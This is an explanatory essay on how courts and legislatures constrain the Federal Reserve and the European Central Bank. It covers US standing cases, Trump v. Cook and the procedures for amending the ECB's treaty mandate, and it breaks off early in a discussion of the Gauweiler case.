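In *Reuss v. Balles* (1978), Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin who owned bonds, challenged the makeup of the Federal Open Market Committee. Five of its twelve votes belong to presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Reuss objected that neither the President nor the Senate has a say in choosing those five, although the Constitution has the President appoint senior federal officials with the Senate's consent. He argued that he could sue because the committee's policies could cost him money as a bondholder. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed,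 calling this harm conjectural because he had not shown any loss. It added that even an actual loss might not be enough, because monetary policy affects every form of wealth and his was therefore a "very generalized grievance" that nearly the whole public shared.

Ostrowski points out that under this rule, the committee's power is so vast that nobody can challenge it in court. The rule has a reasonable defence. A small group harmed by an official will probably lose any vote on the matter and may need a judge, but voters can respond to an official who harms everyone. This defence assumes that voters can hold the official accountable, and they can hold the Fed accountable only through Congress and the President.

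In *Committee for Monetary Reform* (1985), the same court relied on causation and remedy instead. Private plaintiffs had again challenged the committee's membership. Even if judges had removed the five Reserve Bank presidents, the seven governors might have chosen the same interest rate, so the plaintiffs could not show that they would be better off. The court also remarked that judges lacked "both the competence and the authority" to settle such abstract issues, which belonged in political and economic debate. That remark now looks dated because, as Ostrowski notes, the Supreme Court has lately been eager to decide similar questions about whether officials at other agencies hold their posts constitutionally.

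### Senators sent back to the Senate

Reuss had also sued as a member of Congress, arguing that the committee's appointment process infringed his powers as a legislator, and the court held that he lacked standing in that role too. Carl McGowan, a former chief judge of the same court, then proposed in an influential lecture that judges could leave standing aside and decline to hear legislators' suits, an approach lawyers call "equitable discretion".

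The D.C. Circuit adopted McGowan's idea in 1981, when Senator Donald Riegle challenged the committee's membership. If a member of Congress "could obtain substantial relief from his fellow legislators" by passing, repealing or amending a statute, the court said, judges should dismiss the case. In 1987 it dismissed a similar suit by Senator John Melcher and went further, saying that a court would abuse its discretion by hearing such a suit. The Supreme Court declined to review either decision.

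In *Riegle* and *Melcher*, the judges dismissed the senators' cases because Congress can change the committee by amending the Federal Reserve Act through ordinary legislation. They did not find that the senators were wrong about the committee. If the committee's design were set by a treaty that needed every party's consent to change, a senator's colleagues could not offer relief, and the argument for dismissal would fail.

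The rule depends on whether Congress has the power to act, regardless of whether it is likely to. The audit bill of 2016 failed even though most senators who voted supported it. Judges can reasonably answer that a senator who loses a vote should not be able to reverse it in court. That answer works well when the complaint is that the Fed has misread its statute, because Congress wrote the statute and can clarify what it meant. It works much less well for Riegle and Melcher's actual complaint, that the statute itself violates the Constitution. The Constitution binds Congress as well as the Fed, and a majority that likes the present arrangement has no reason to correct it. Courts had already denied private investors standing, so the rule against legislators left hardly anyone who could raise the question.

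### A shareholder in a rescued company

The 2008 rescue of AIG gave one plaintiff a more concrete complaint. The New York Fed lent the insurer $85 billion, and the federal government acquired 79.9 per cent of its equity. Starr International, then one of AIG's largest private shareholders, argued that section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend but not the government to take ownership of a company. The Court of Federal Claims agreed in 2015 but awarded no money, because it thought that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

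The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, reversed the decision in 2017 without settling whether section 13(3) allowed the deal. It held that the right to sue over the terms belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. Shareholders can enforce a company's rights only if its managers refuse to do so for reasons other than good-faith business judgement, and AIG's directors had decided in 2013 not to join the case.

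Hand's reasons for restraint had little force here, because the dispute was about what the statute permits, the loan was long over, and a trial court had already heard the evidence. Rescued companies rarely sue their rescuers, so if only the company may sue, courts will almost never review the terms of a rescue. A competitor might be allowed to sue, since American courts sometimes let a firm challenge a benefit that the government has given to its rival.

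### Banks that would rather comply

When the Fed regulates banks, courts treat it like any other agency, but there are few cases. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most lawsuits against federal agencies, allows review only of "final" action, and much of bank supervision never becomes final. Examiners talk with a bank continuously, raise concerns and expect it to fix them. They may discipline a bank whenever they consider its practices "unsafe or unsound", and regulators can also block its mergers or fine it. A bank may therefore choose to comply even if it would win in court.

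Ostrowski cites the law professor Julie Andersen Hill's study of the capital enforcement actions that regulators made public between 1993 and 2010. Hill found the Fed less likely than other bank regulators to bring serious formal actions and much more likely to use written agreements, which no court can enforce. The study covers only one type of enforcement, but its findings fit what other scholars have reported about the Fed's informality.

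### The lawyers who read the statute

Because courts rarely rule, the Fed's own lawyers interpret its mandate from day to day. The Board has a Legal Division in Washington, and the New York Fed has its own legal group. According to Letzler and Waibel, these lawyers have been building up legal guidance for over a century, and most of it is secret.

Scholars disagree about how much power this gives the lawyers. Peter Conti-Brown, who has written a history of the Fed's independence, argues that after the 2008 crisis they were making policy as well as interpreting law, where outsiders could not evaluate their work. He especially criticizes Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel from 2004 to 2017, and connects his legal interpretations to the refusal to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Letzler and Waibel think the influence ran the other way. Section 13(3) requires collateral "to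 the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank, and in their view the Fed's bankers told the lawyers that Lehman had none, then blamed them for the resulting legal conclusion.

The wording supports Letzler and Waibel on this point. If the legal test is whether the lender is satisfied, the decision rests mostly with the lender, and lawyers can add little. But this also means that the provision limits the Fed less than it seems to.

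In December 2023 the Fed released limited excerpts from its "Doomsday Book", an internal compilation of legal authorities on what it may do in a financial crisis. Imre Kuvvet, a finance professor, had filed a public records request for it. He concluded that lawyers at the New York Fed and the Board disagree about emergency lending and open market operations. The New York Fed's lawyers read the Federal Reserve Act broadly and sometimes rely on past practice where the statute gives no clear authority, while the Board's lawyers are more cautious. In crises, the New York view has tended to prevail.

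The excerpts are too short to show how often the disagreement has changed a decision. The reliance on practice still matters, because when the Fed does something of doubtful legality in an emergency and nobody can sue, its lawyers can cite that episode as authority in the next emergency. Ostrowski argues that courts constrain the Fed even when they hear no case, because officials consider how a court would treat what they plan to do. That constraint is much weaker when officials expect no court to hear the case.

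### Who may sit on the Board

Courts have been far more willing to act when the dispute concerns a person's job. On August 20, 2025, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud. The letter alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, President Trump called for her resignation on social media. On August 25 he sent her a letter dismissing her, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor.

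Unlike Reuss, Cook had an injury that nobody else shared, because she was the one dismissed. A district court ordered that she stay in office while her case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) five of the nine justices refused, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts.

The government argued that only the President could judge whether he had "cause". Roberts agreed that only the President could decide to remove a governor, but held that courts must interpret the limits Congress had set. The government also argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence counted as cause. Cook replied that cause covered only a few specific failings, such as neglect of duty, and not private conduct before she took office. The majority rejected both definitions and required a "substantial threshold", which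 depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. With a lower threshold, a president could use any misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

The majority decided the case on procedural grounds. Before dismissing a governor who holds a fixed term, the President must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond and set a deadline. He may do this in writing, but a social media post demanding the governor's resignation was not enough. The majority also held that a court can keep a governor in office while her lawsuit is pending. Otherwise a president could fire a governor without cause and keep her out of office for years before she won.

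The Supreme Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether the alleged fraud would count as cause. Those questions depend on facts that no court had yet established. The President may try again to remove her with proper notice, and she may then sue again.

On the same day, the justices decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that enforces competition and consumer law. They voted six to three to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of such agencies (Mueller, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*, 2026). *The End of For-Cause Removal* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) quotes the dissent by the three liberal justices, who wrote that 90 years of precedent and 140 years of political practice "should have been more than enough to resolve this case". Justice Sonia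 Sotomayor warned in court that the decision could bring "submission, instability, and even oppression" (WTTW News, *Supreme Court Says Fed’s Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now*, 2026).

The *Cook* majority put the Fed in a different category because of its history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and private shareholders chose most of the directors of both. In the majority's view, these charters show that the founding generation wanted to keep the President from controlling money, and the Fed continues that tradition.

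Justice Clarence Thomas disputed the history, writing that the early banks did not set monetary policy or regulate other banks and that the Fed's designers modeled it on European central banks, especially Germany's Reichsbank. He regards the Board's powers to fine banks, regulate financial firms and bar people from the industry as executive powers that the President must control. He also thought that the alleged fraud was sufficient cause and that the Act required no hearing. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch objected that the majority had written a full-length opinion on difficult questions before the lower courts had developed the record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett said that the Fed's constitutional status was outside the case because the government had not challenged it. She also saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

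Thomas's argument about the early banks is strong, since they had few of the Board's powers over private firms. Roberts answered that the principle matters more than the exact form. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a separate opinion that the Court should settle the question at once because, after *Slaughter*, even a short period of doubt about the Fed could cause economic turmoil. Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases, so the line between the Fed and other agencies depends heavily on them.

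### Protecting governors and limiting the Fed

*Cook* is the most important American judgment on the Fed in decades, but it does not address what the Fed may buy or whom it may lend to. A court that protects a governor settles who will vote on such questions. Even a complete win for Cook would leave the legality of the Fed's bond purchases as uncertain as before.

The protection may even make it harder to correct a mistake about the Fed's powers, because a president can't dismiss governors over policy and most of the people the policy affects can't sue. A president might have cause to dismiss a governor who knowingly voted for an unlawful programme, since the misconduct would bear directly on her duties, but the justices did not address that possibility.

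In one footnote the justices did connect the governors' protection from removal to the Fed's powers. They upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers, but added that they were not suggesting that Congress could give it more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) lists as an open question how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors are protected. If Congress gave the Fed a job far from monetary policy, a president might now argue that the governors had lost their protection, at least for that job. That argument would limit Congress more than the Fed, because Congress would have to weigh each new task against the risk to the Fed's independence.

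The majority left everything else to the legislature, much as the judges had done in *Riegle* and *Melcher*. Any change to the scheme, Roberts wrote, "must come from Congress, not the courts". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could list the specific causes that justify removal, spell out how the hearing works, drop the hearing, or delete the protection against removal altogether.

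### Two decisions from 2024

Two other Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge federal agencies. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. A few days later, it ruled in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* that the six-year limit for challenging a federal rule now starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issued it, so a new business can challenge an old rule.

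The Fed was the defendant in *Corner Post*. In 2010 Congress told it to limit the fees that shops pay banks on debit card purchases, and it issued the rule in 2011. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018, argued that the Fed had set the limit too high. The rule's history shows how much the change in approach can matter. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit largely upheld the rule, deferring to the Fed's interpretation. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota read the same statute without deference and struck the rule down, but suspended his decision to allow an appeal.

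In December 2024 the Federal Reserve Board announced that it would revise its annual stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in a recession, citing the "evolving legal landscape". Groups representing banks sued over the tests the next day. This supports Ostrowski's point that the threat of a lawsuit can constrain the Fed before a judge has ruled, at least when the threat is realistic.

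The Fed sometimes wins under closer review. Custodia, a Wyoming bank specialising in digital assets, sued after the Kansas City Fed refused it a master account, which a bank needs to use the Fed's payment system directly. Custodia argued that the statute entitled every eligible bank to an account. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that Reserve Banks have discretion to refuse.

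Courts heard Corner Post's and Custodia's arguments about what the statute means because each had suffered its own loss. Corner Post paid a fee on each card sale, and Custodia had its application refused. An interest rate decision doesn't harm anyone so distinctly, and neither of the 2024 decisions relaxes the rules on standing. *Loper Bright* changes how a judge reads a statute once a case is properly in court. It also lets Congress give an agency discretion, as Congress did when it let the Reserve Bank decide whether its collateral was sufficient. Roberts cited *Loper Bright* in *Cook*, so the Court has already applied it to the Federal Reserve Act, but to limit the President's power over the Fed rather than the Fed's own power.

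Emergency lending is probably where a challenge to the Fed's mandate has the best chance. A judge would now interpret the legal phrase "broad-based eligibility" independently, and a company shut out of a programme might be able to show an injury of its own. The judge would still have to decide how much to defer to the Fed, and Ostrowski finds that courts defer to different degrees when it makes monetary policy, lends or regulates. But when interest rates are near zero, the Fed has used its lending powers to carry out monetary policy, and the precedents give little guidance on how much to defer when a programme does both.

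## How hard it is to amend the European Central Bank's mandate

When Senators Riegle and Melcher sued over the Federal Open Market Committee, judges told them to pursue the matter in the Senate, because Congress can change the committee by ordinary legislation. By contrast, changing the ECB's main objective requires the agreement of all 27 EU member states, including the six that do not use the euro. Ministers and the European Parliament can change some other parts of the mandate by majority vote, but they have seldom tried.

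### The ordinary revision procedure

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out an ordinary revision procedure, which has five stages and can change anything in the treaties and their protocols.

1. A national government, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) sends a proposal to the Council, where national ministers meet. The Council passes it to the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, and national parliaments receive notice.
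2. The European Council consults Parliament and the Commission, then decides by simple majority whether to examine the proposal. Fourteen leaders are enough.
3. A Convention of national parliamentarians, national leaders, members of the European Parliament and the Commission agrees on a recommendation by consensus. The ECB gives its opinion on institutional changes in monetary matters. If the amendment is small, the leaders may skip the Convention with Parliament's consent.
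4. Representatives of the governments settle the final text, and every government must accept it.
5. Every member state ratifies the text under its own constitution.

A majority can therefore open the process, but a single government can stop it at the fourth stage, and a single parliament or electorate can stop it at the fifth. If four fifths of the states (22 of 27) have ratified after two years and others are having difficulty, the matter goes back to the European Council under the treaty. This guarantees little more than a discussion, because the leaders gain no power to bring the amendment into force.

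The last general revision of the EU treaties took most of a decade. A Convention drafted a Constitutional Treaty in 2002 and 2003, French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, and governments kept much of its content in the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007. Irish voters rejected that treaty in 2008, then accepted it in October 2009, and it took effect two months later. Even a minor amendment to give the European Parliament 18 extra members for a few years, made without a Convention, took 17 months from signature to entry into force.

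Governments wrote the ECB's mandate into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and have made three general revisions of the treaties since, leaving price stability as the primary objective each time. The Lisbon Treaty did change the secondary objective slightly, but indirectly. The ECB must help to achieve the Union's aims, which are listed in a different article. That list used to include "a high level of employment" and now includes full employment. Governments can therefore change what the ECB is supposed to support without changing the rules on monetary policy.

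### A shortcut that keeps every veto

Article 48(6) sets out a simplified revision procedure that requires neither a Convention nor a conference of governments. The idea comes from the failed Constitutional Treaty. In 2004 Austria's central bank, the OeNB, noted that the treaty would allow changes to some provisions on monetary union without either meeting. The European Council consults Parliament, the Commission and, where monetary institutions are affected, the ECB, and then decides unanimously. Every member state must still approve the decision under its own constitution.

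The simplified revision procedure can change only Part Three of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which includes the chapter on monetary policy, and it cannot increase the Union's competences. In *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (2020), the constitutional lawyer Nik de Boer and the philosopher Jens van 't Klooster argue that governments could use this procedure to clarify the mandate. They reason that monetary policy already belongs exclusively to the Union, so a clearer mandate would not give the Union any new power.

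The simplified revision procedure, which can change only Part Three of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is probably enough for clarifications. It could add, say, a procedure by which Parliament and the Council advise the ECB on its secondary objective. But the most important rules also appear outside Part Three. Price stability is the primary objective in Article 127, which is in Part Three, but also in Article 282 and the ECB's Statute, which are not. The ban on monetary financing appears in both Article 123, in Part Three, and Article 21 of the Statute. A simplified revision would leave the provisions outside Part Three in force, so demoting price stability or lifting the ban would require the ordinary procedure.

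### Sixty-eight political bodies

Dezernat Zukunft's *Democratically Embedded Central Banking* claims that changing the written mandate requires the consent of 68 distinct political bodies, and uses the figure to argue for a mandate that expires every ten years. The essay does not list the bodies or explain the count.

Simple addition can produce the same number. The 27 member states have 39 parliamentary chambers, because 12 of their parliaments have two. Adding the 27 governments gives 66, and adding the European Parliament and the Commission gives 68. This is only a guess at the think tank's method, and such a count would be doubtful in several places. Parliament and the Commission cannot veto the final text, although they sit in a Convention that works by consensus. Belgium's regional parliaments also vote on EU treaties, which would raise the total. Ireland's upper house can only delay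 the bill that a new treaty requires, and Irish voters, who usually have the final say, are not in the count.

Amending the European Central Bank's mandate requires the consent of every EU member state, not only the monetary union states that the essay mentions. Sweden, for example, does not use the euro but could still block a change.

Political scientists use the term veto player for a person or body whose agreement a change needs, and they consider how far the players disagree as well as how many there are. A government usually controls its lower chamber, so the two are rarely separate obstacles. The count with the firmest legal basis is the 27 member states, each of which has its own rules for approving an amendment.

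### Bank supervision by unanimous vote

Governments can give the ECB one kind of additional power without revising the treaties. Under Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council may assign it specific tasks in supervising banks and other financial firms, except insurers. All the governments in the Council must agree, but their countries do not have to ratify the decision.

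EU governments used Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to make the ECB a bank supervisor during the euro crisis, when weak banks and indebted governments were weakening each other. Euro area leaders called for a single supervisor in June 2012, the Council adopted the regulation in October 2013, and the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014. The treaty gives the Governing Council the final say at the ECB, but countries outside the euro have no seat on it. To work around this, the regulation set up a separate Supervisory Board, whose draft decisions take effect unless the Governing Council objects.

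Çınar's *The Monetary Interregnum* lists supervision among the new duties that raised the question of how much power an unelected body should hold. Supervision may also be hard to take back from the ECB. Article 127(6) has no separate procedure for withdrawing a task, so governments would presumably have to agree unanimously again, and a single government could block the withdrawal.

### Market operations by ordinary legislation

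Under Article 129(3), Parliament and the Council can amend some articles of the Statute by ordinary legislation, including those on minimum reserves, clearing and payment systems, and market operations (Article 18). Parliament votes by majority, and in the Council at least 15 of the 27 states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, must support a Commission proposal. This is demanding, but it is the same kind of difficulty as getting a bill through the House and past a filibuster in the Senate.

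However, neither Parliament nor the Council can start the process. The Commission may propose an amendment after consulting the ECB. The ECB may also recommend one, but the Statute requires its Governing Council to agree unanimously first.

The ECB has sought an amendment under Article 129(3) once, over clearing houses. A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and pays if one of them defaults. In 2011 the ECB published a policy requiring clearing houses with a large business in euro securities to be located in the euro area. Many of them were in London, and the United Kingdom sued. According to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website, the EU's General Court annulled the requirement and pointed out that the ECB could seek an amendment under Article 129(3).

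In June 2017, the ECB recommended amending Article 22 of its Statute to cover the clearing of securities. Parliament and the Council then rewrote the proposal, and in March 2019 the ECB (2019) withdrew its recommendation because the Governing Council unanimously thought the new text no longer met the ECB's aims. According to Agence Europe's *ECB dissatisfied with outcome of European Parliament/Council of the EU agreement* (2019), the ECB believed the changes would "seriously distort" its proposal and interfere with its independence in monetary policy. The legislative database Parltrack lists the procedure as lapsed or withdrawn.

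In this case a court enforced a limit and the ECB asked the legislature for more power, much as the Fed would have to do. But the ECB could withdraw its proposal when legislators wanted different terms, whereas a Federal Reserve chair who asks for a new power cannot withdraw the bill when Congress attaches conditions. The Commission could also propose an amendment, which the ECB could not withdraw, but it does not seem to have done so for Article 18, which governs bond purchases.

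### Definitions by the Council

Article 125(2) allows the Council to "specify definitions" for the ban on monetary financing and two related prohibitions. The Commission must propose the definitions, and the Council must consult Parliament.

The Council did this in Regulation 3603/93, adopted in December 1993, before the ECB existed. The regulation defines overdrafts, credit facilities and the public sector. For example, it allows a central bank to lend to a government during the day if the government repays by the evening. Under the preamble, central banks must not use purchases on the secondary market to get around the ban. But the regulation does not define when a purchase does so, and courts have had to decide this for the ECB's bond programmes.

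### Why governments left the bond purchases alone

De Boer and van 't Klooster think politicians have neglected these opportunities. Since 2008 the ECB has made far-reaching choices for which its mandate provides no clear basis, a problem they call a democratic authorisation gap. They suggest that Parliament and the Council could amend Article 18 to specify when the ECB may buy bonds, and that the Council could define which purchases are compatible with the ban. The Council could also use its broad economic policy guidelines to explain how it expects the ECB to support the Union's general economic policies.

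Such steps would make it clearer that elected politicians approved of what the ECB was doing, but they would do less to settle the legal disputes. Article 18 already allows the ECB to buy "marketable instruments", so critics could hardly claim that it had no power to buy bonds. They argued instead that certain programmes broke the ban in Article 123, or amounted to economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states. Parliament and the Council cannot amend Article 123 by ordinary legislation, so even if they added a detailed clause on bond purchases to Article 18, a plaintiff could still ask a court whether purchases under it were a disguised way of financing governments.

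A definition under Article 125(2) would address the ban more directly. But the Council may only define the ban, not repeal it, and judges could annul a definition that left it without effect. The ministers drafting the definition would also represent the governments whose borrowing the ban restricts, so a lenient definition would look suspicious.

Governments also have political reasons not to define the mandate themselves. A strict definition could prevent the ECB from calming a panic in the bond market, and ministers from creditor countries would not want to sign a loose one. If governments do nothing, the ECB makes the decision and receives the criticism. Binder and Spindel argue that Congress delegates monetary policy because politicians want someone to blame, and this explanation seems to fit European governments just as well.

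De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that this silence does not amount to democratic consent, because informal support is ambiguous and voters cannot hold anyone to account for it. As in Congress, silence may mean only that a minority is blocking a change, and where unanimity is required, a single government can block it. Silence is somewhat better evidence of consent under Articles 125(2) and 129(3), where a majority would be enough to make a change, although the Commission would first have to propose it.

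### What governments did change

In March 2003 EU leaders changed the rules on who votes in the Governing Council. They expected many more countries to adopt the euro and did not want two or three dozen people voting at every meeting. The Treaty of Nice had recently added a clause that let them change these rules without a general treaty revision. The clause required unanimity among the leaders and ratification in every member state.

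Under the new rules, the six members of the Executive Board always vote, and the national governors share 15 votes. With 21 countries in the euro, the governors of the five largest, measured by economy and financial sector, share four votes, and the other 16 share 11. The president of the Bundesbank therefore has no vote about a fifth of the time. When a 22nd country joins, the governors will form three groups instead of two. The amendment changed who takes the ECB's decisions, but not its objectives, tasks or instruments.

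Governments used the simplified procedure in 2011 to add a third paragraph to Article 136 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its two sentences allow the euro countries to set up a fund to protect the stability of the euro area and require strict conditions for any help from it. The European Council adopted the text in March 2011, but it did not take effect until May 2013. The Czech president, Václav Klaus, refused to sign the ratification, even though his country did not use the euro and would not have to pay into the fund. His successor signed it in April 2013.

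### Treaties outside the treaties

The euro countries set up their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, by a separate treaty without waiting for the amendment. The treaty could take effect once states providing 90 per cent of the capital had ratified it, which happened in September 2012, about six months before the Czech signature. In its *Pringle* judgment, the Court of Justice confirmed that they had not needed the amendment first.

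Governments also went outside the EU treaties to tighten budget discipline. In December 2011 most of them wanted to write stricter rules into those treaties, but the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused. Three months later, 25 of the 27 member states at the time signed a separate treaty. It needed ratification by only 12 euro countries and took effect at the start of 2013.

Separate treaties cannot override the EU treaties, so governments could not use one to change the ECB's objectives or lift the ban on monetary financing. But they can use one to create institutions outside the ECB, such as a rescue fund, and the ECB has sometimes relied on these. In 2012 it announced a plan to buy the bonds of governments under pressure, provided they had accepted a programme from the rescue fund. De Boer and van 't Klooster consider this a marked improvement on an earlier purchase programme,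 because finance ministers, who answer to national parliaments, had to approve the conditions.

The legality of this approach is not completely settled. In *Act of approval to ESM amendments* (2022), a challenge to later changes to the fund, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, accepted that international treaties can bring about "de facto changes" to the Union's legal framework. It left open whether EU law or the German constitution permits such changes outside Article 48. The changes to the fund also ran into the problem that governments had hoped to avoid, because every member must ratify amendments to the fund's treaty and Italy's lower house voted these down in December 2023.

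### Treaty reform in 2026

In June 2022 the European Parliament used its right to request a revision of the treaties for the first time. *Raising the stakes on constitutional reform* (Duff, 2023) describes how the request stalled at the first stage, when the Council should have passed it to the European Council. The French government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, did nothing with it. The Czech presidency sent member states a questionnaire, with predictably negative results, and the Swedish presidency had not moved the request forward by March 2023. Duff, a former member of the Parliament who favours a federal Europe, thinks the Council broke its treaty obligations. Parliament could have taken the Council to the Court of Justice but did not.

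Parliament followed this with a much longer list of amendments in November 2023, in a resolution published on EUR-Lex and reproduced in a Council of the EU document that year. Among other things, Parliament asked for exclusive EU powers over the environment and biodiversity and shared powers over public health. The Council did forward this resolution to the leaders. By early October 2026 there was no sign that they had voted on calling a Convention.

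These proposals have included little about central banking. Duff complains that Parliament's economic committee "mostly contents itself with generalities" and proposed no concrete reform of economic governance beyond the article on emergency aid. He himself would make the ECB a lender of last resort and let it supervise the whole financial industry, which would mean deleting the exception for insurers.

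One of Parliament's demands of June 2022 could affect the ECB indirectly. It concerns the passerelle, or bridging clause, in Article 48(7), which lets the European Council move many Council decisions from unanimity to majority voting. Using the clause requires unanimity among the leaders and Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can block it within six months. Duff says nobody has been able to use it. Parliament wants a qualified majority of leaders to be enough. If it succeeded, the leaders might be able to let the Council decide by majority vote on new supervisory tasks for the ECB under Article 127(6).

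The prospect of new EU members has revived the question of treaty change, according to *När spelreglerna skrivs om* ("When the rules of the game are rewritten"), a publication from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS). It reports that several governments, including Sweden's, resist treaty change because the ordinary procedure is long and politically sensitive. Each new member would add another veto, so governments that want an easier procedure have a reason to secure it before enlargement. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, observes that the treaties already allow a great deal of reform that governments have mostly not pursued. As of 2026, according to Çınar, the ECB's legal framework had undergone no major change.

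The ECB has twice changed the inflation figure that guides its interest rate decisions, without any of these procedures. In 1998 it defined price stability as inflation below 2 per cent. In 2003 it said that it would aim for a rate below, but close to, 2 per cent. In 2021 it adopted a target of exactly 2 per cent and said that inflation below the target was as undesirable as inflation above it. The treaties do not define price stability, so the Governing Council could make each change on its own authority.

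| Element | Who can change it, and how | Has anyone used the procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Price stability as the first objective | All member states, by ordinary revision; simplified revision reaches only one of the copies | Not to change this objective |
| Ban on monetary financing | All member states, by ordinary revision; simplified revision reaches only one of the copies | Not to change the ban |
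| Definitions of terms in the ban | Council by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal (Article 125(2)) | Yes, in 1993 |
| Market operations and lending | Parliament and Council by ordinary legislation (Article 129(3)) | No sign of an attempt |
| Clearing and payment systems | Parliament and Council by ordinary legislation (Article 129(3)) | The ECB tried in 2017 and withdrew in 2019 |
| Limits on minimum reserves and fines | Council, on a Commission proposal or an ECB recommendation (Article 129(4)) | Yes, in 1998 |
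| Bank supervision | Council by unanimity (Article 127(6)) | Yes, in 2013 |
| Voting in the Governing Council | European Council by unanimity, then approval in every state | Yes, in 2003, under an earlier version of the clause |
| Numerical definition of price stability | The ECB's Governing Council | Yes, in 2003 and 2021 |

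## How European courts came to set the European Central Bank's limits

EU governments never settled when a bond purchase becomes a disguised loan to a government, or where monetary policy ends and economic policy begins. Judges have had to decide both questions, mostly because German voters kept bringing cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has upheld both of the ECB government bond programmes that came before it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe accepted the first of those rulings in 2016 but rejected the second in 2020.

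### How a voter's complaint reaches Luxembourg

A private person can usually challenge an EU act in the EU courts in Luxembourg only if it affects that person directly and individually, and a bond-buying programme affects everyone. Henry Reuss lost his American case for much the same reason. But German voters can sue under their own constitution.

Article 38 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives citizens the right to vote for the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court interprets this to include a right to a Bundestag that keeps substantial power to make decisions. If an EU institution uses a power that Germany never transferred, every voter loses some influence. Any voter may therefore bring a complaint to the court, even though millions of others could bring the same one.

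German judges cannot give orders to the ECB, so successful complaints are directed at German institutions. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints against the ECB's decisions but upheld complaints that the German government and the Bundestag had failed to object to those decisions.

When a complaint depends on EU law, the German judges pause the case and send questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, a step called a preliminary reference. The Court answers them without deciding the dispute, and the German judges then finish the case. The Court holds that its answer binds the German judges and that no national court may declare an EU act invalid.

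The German court has never fully agreed. It claims a power of ultra vires review, under which it may refuse to apply EU acts that go beyond the powers the member states conferred. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, the judges first raised the idea in a case about EU directives, developed it in their Maastricht Treaty ruling, and gave it its present name in their Lisbon Treaty ruling. They set out the rules in the *Honeywell* decision, which requires German courts to use the power in a way that is friendly to Europe.

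The ECB's independence does not exempt it from judicial review. In 2003, in a dispute over whether the EU's anti-fraud office could investigate the ECB, the Court of Justice held that independence protects the bank only when it uses the powers it has been given, so the bank cannot decide for itself how far those powers extend.

Some governments wanted to stop challenges to the ECB from reaching the European Court of Justice through German courts. When the first German reference on bond purchases arrived, eight governments, the European Parliament, the Commission and the ECB objected to all or part of it. Spain argued that German procedure let citizens bring a direct challenge that the treaties did not allow. Italy said there was no point in answering a court that did not consider itself bound by the answer. The Court of Justice replied that a national court decides which questions it needs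 to ask, and that the answer it gave would be binding.

### *Pringle*: a line drawn by objectives

The first of the four cases challenged an action by governments. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, sued to stop Ireland from joining the euro area's rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism. He argued that lending on such a scale would put more euros into circulation and affect prices, and that only the ECB had authority over these matters. The Irish Supreme Court referred questions from the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

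The treaties do not define monetary policy, so in *Pringle* (2012) the Court of Justice of the European Union looked mainly at the purpose of the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that lends to euro area governments, and then at the means it used. The fund's purpose was to keep the euro area as a whole stable, which the judges considered distinct from keeping prices stable, even if its loans might affect inflation indirectly. They also found that lending to a government was clearly not monetary policy. The fund could not set interest rates or issue money, and had to finance itself from its members' capital and by borrowing.

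The judges also held that the ban on monetary financing applies only to central banks, so governments may lend to each other. Such help must be indispensable to the stability of the euro area and come with strict conditions. Pringle also argued that governments had used the wrong procedure to amend the treaties. The judges reviewed the procedure and rejected his argument, so even a treaty amendment that governments agree on unanimously is open to some review.

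The ruling gave the ECB a useful test without requiring it to change anything. A measure aimed at price stability could now count as monetary policy whatever its side effects. Because the ECB states the aims of its own programmes, it has considerable influence over whether they pass.

### *Gauweiler*: a programme that the ECB never had to use

In the summer of 2012, investors were demanding very high interest from several euro area governments. The ECB thought part of that interest was compensation for the risk that the euro would break up. Banks' borrowing costs tend to follow those of their governments, so a cut in the ECB's interest rate did little for firms and households in those countries.

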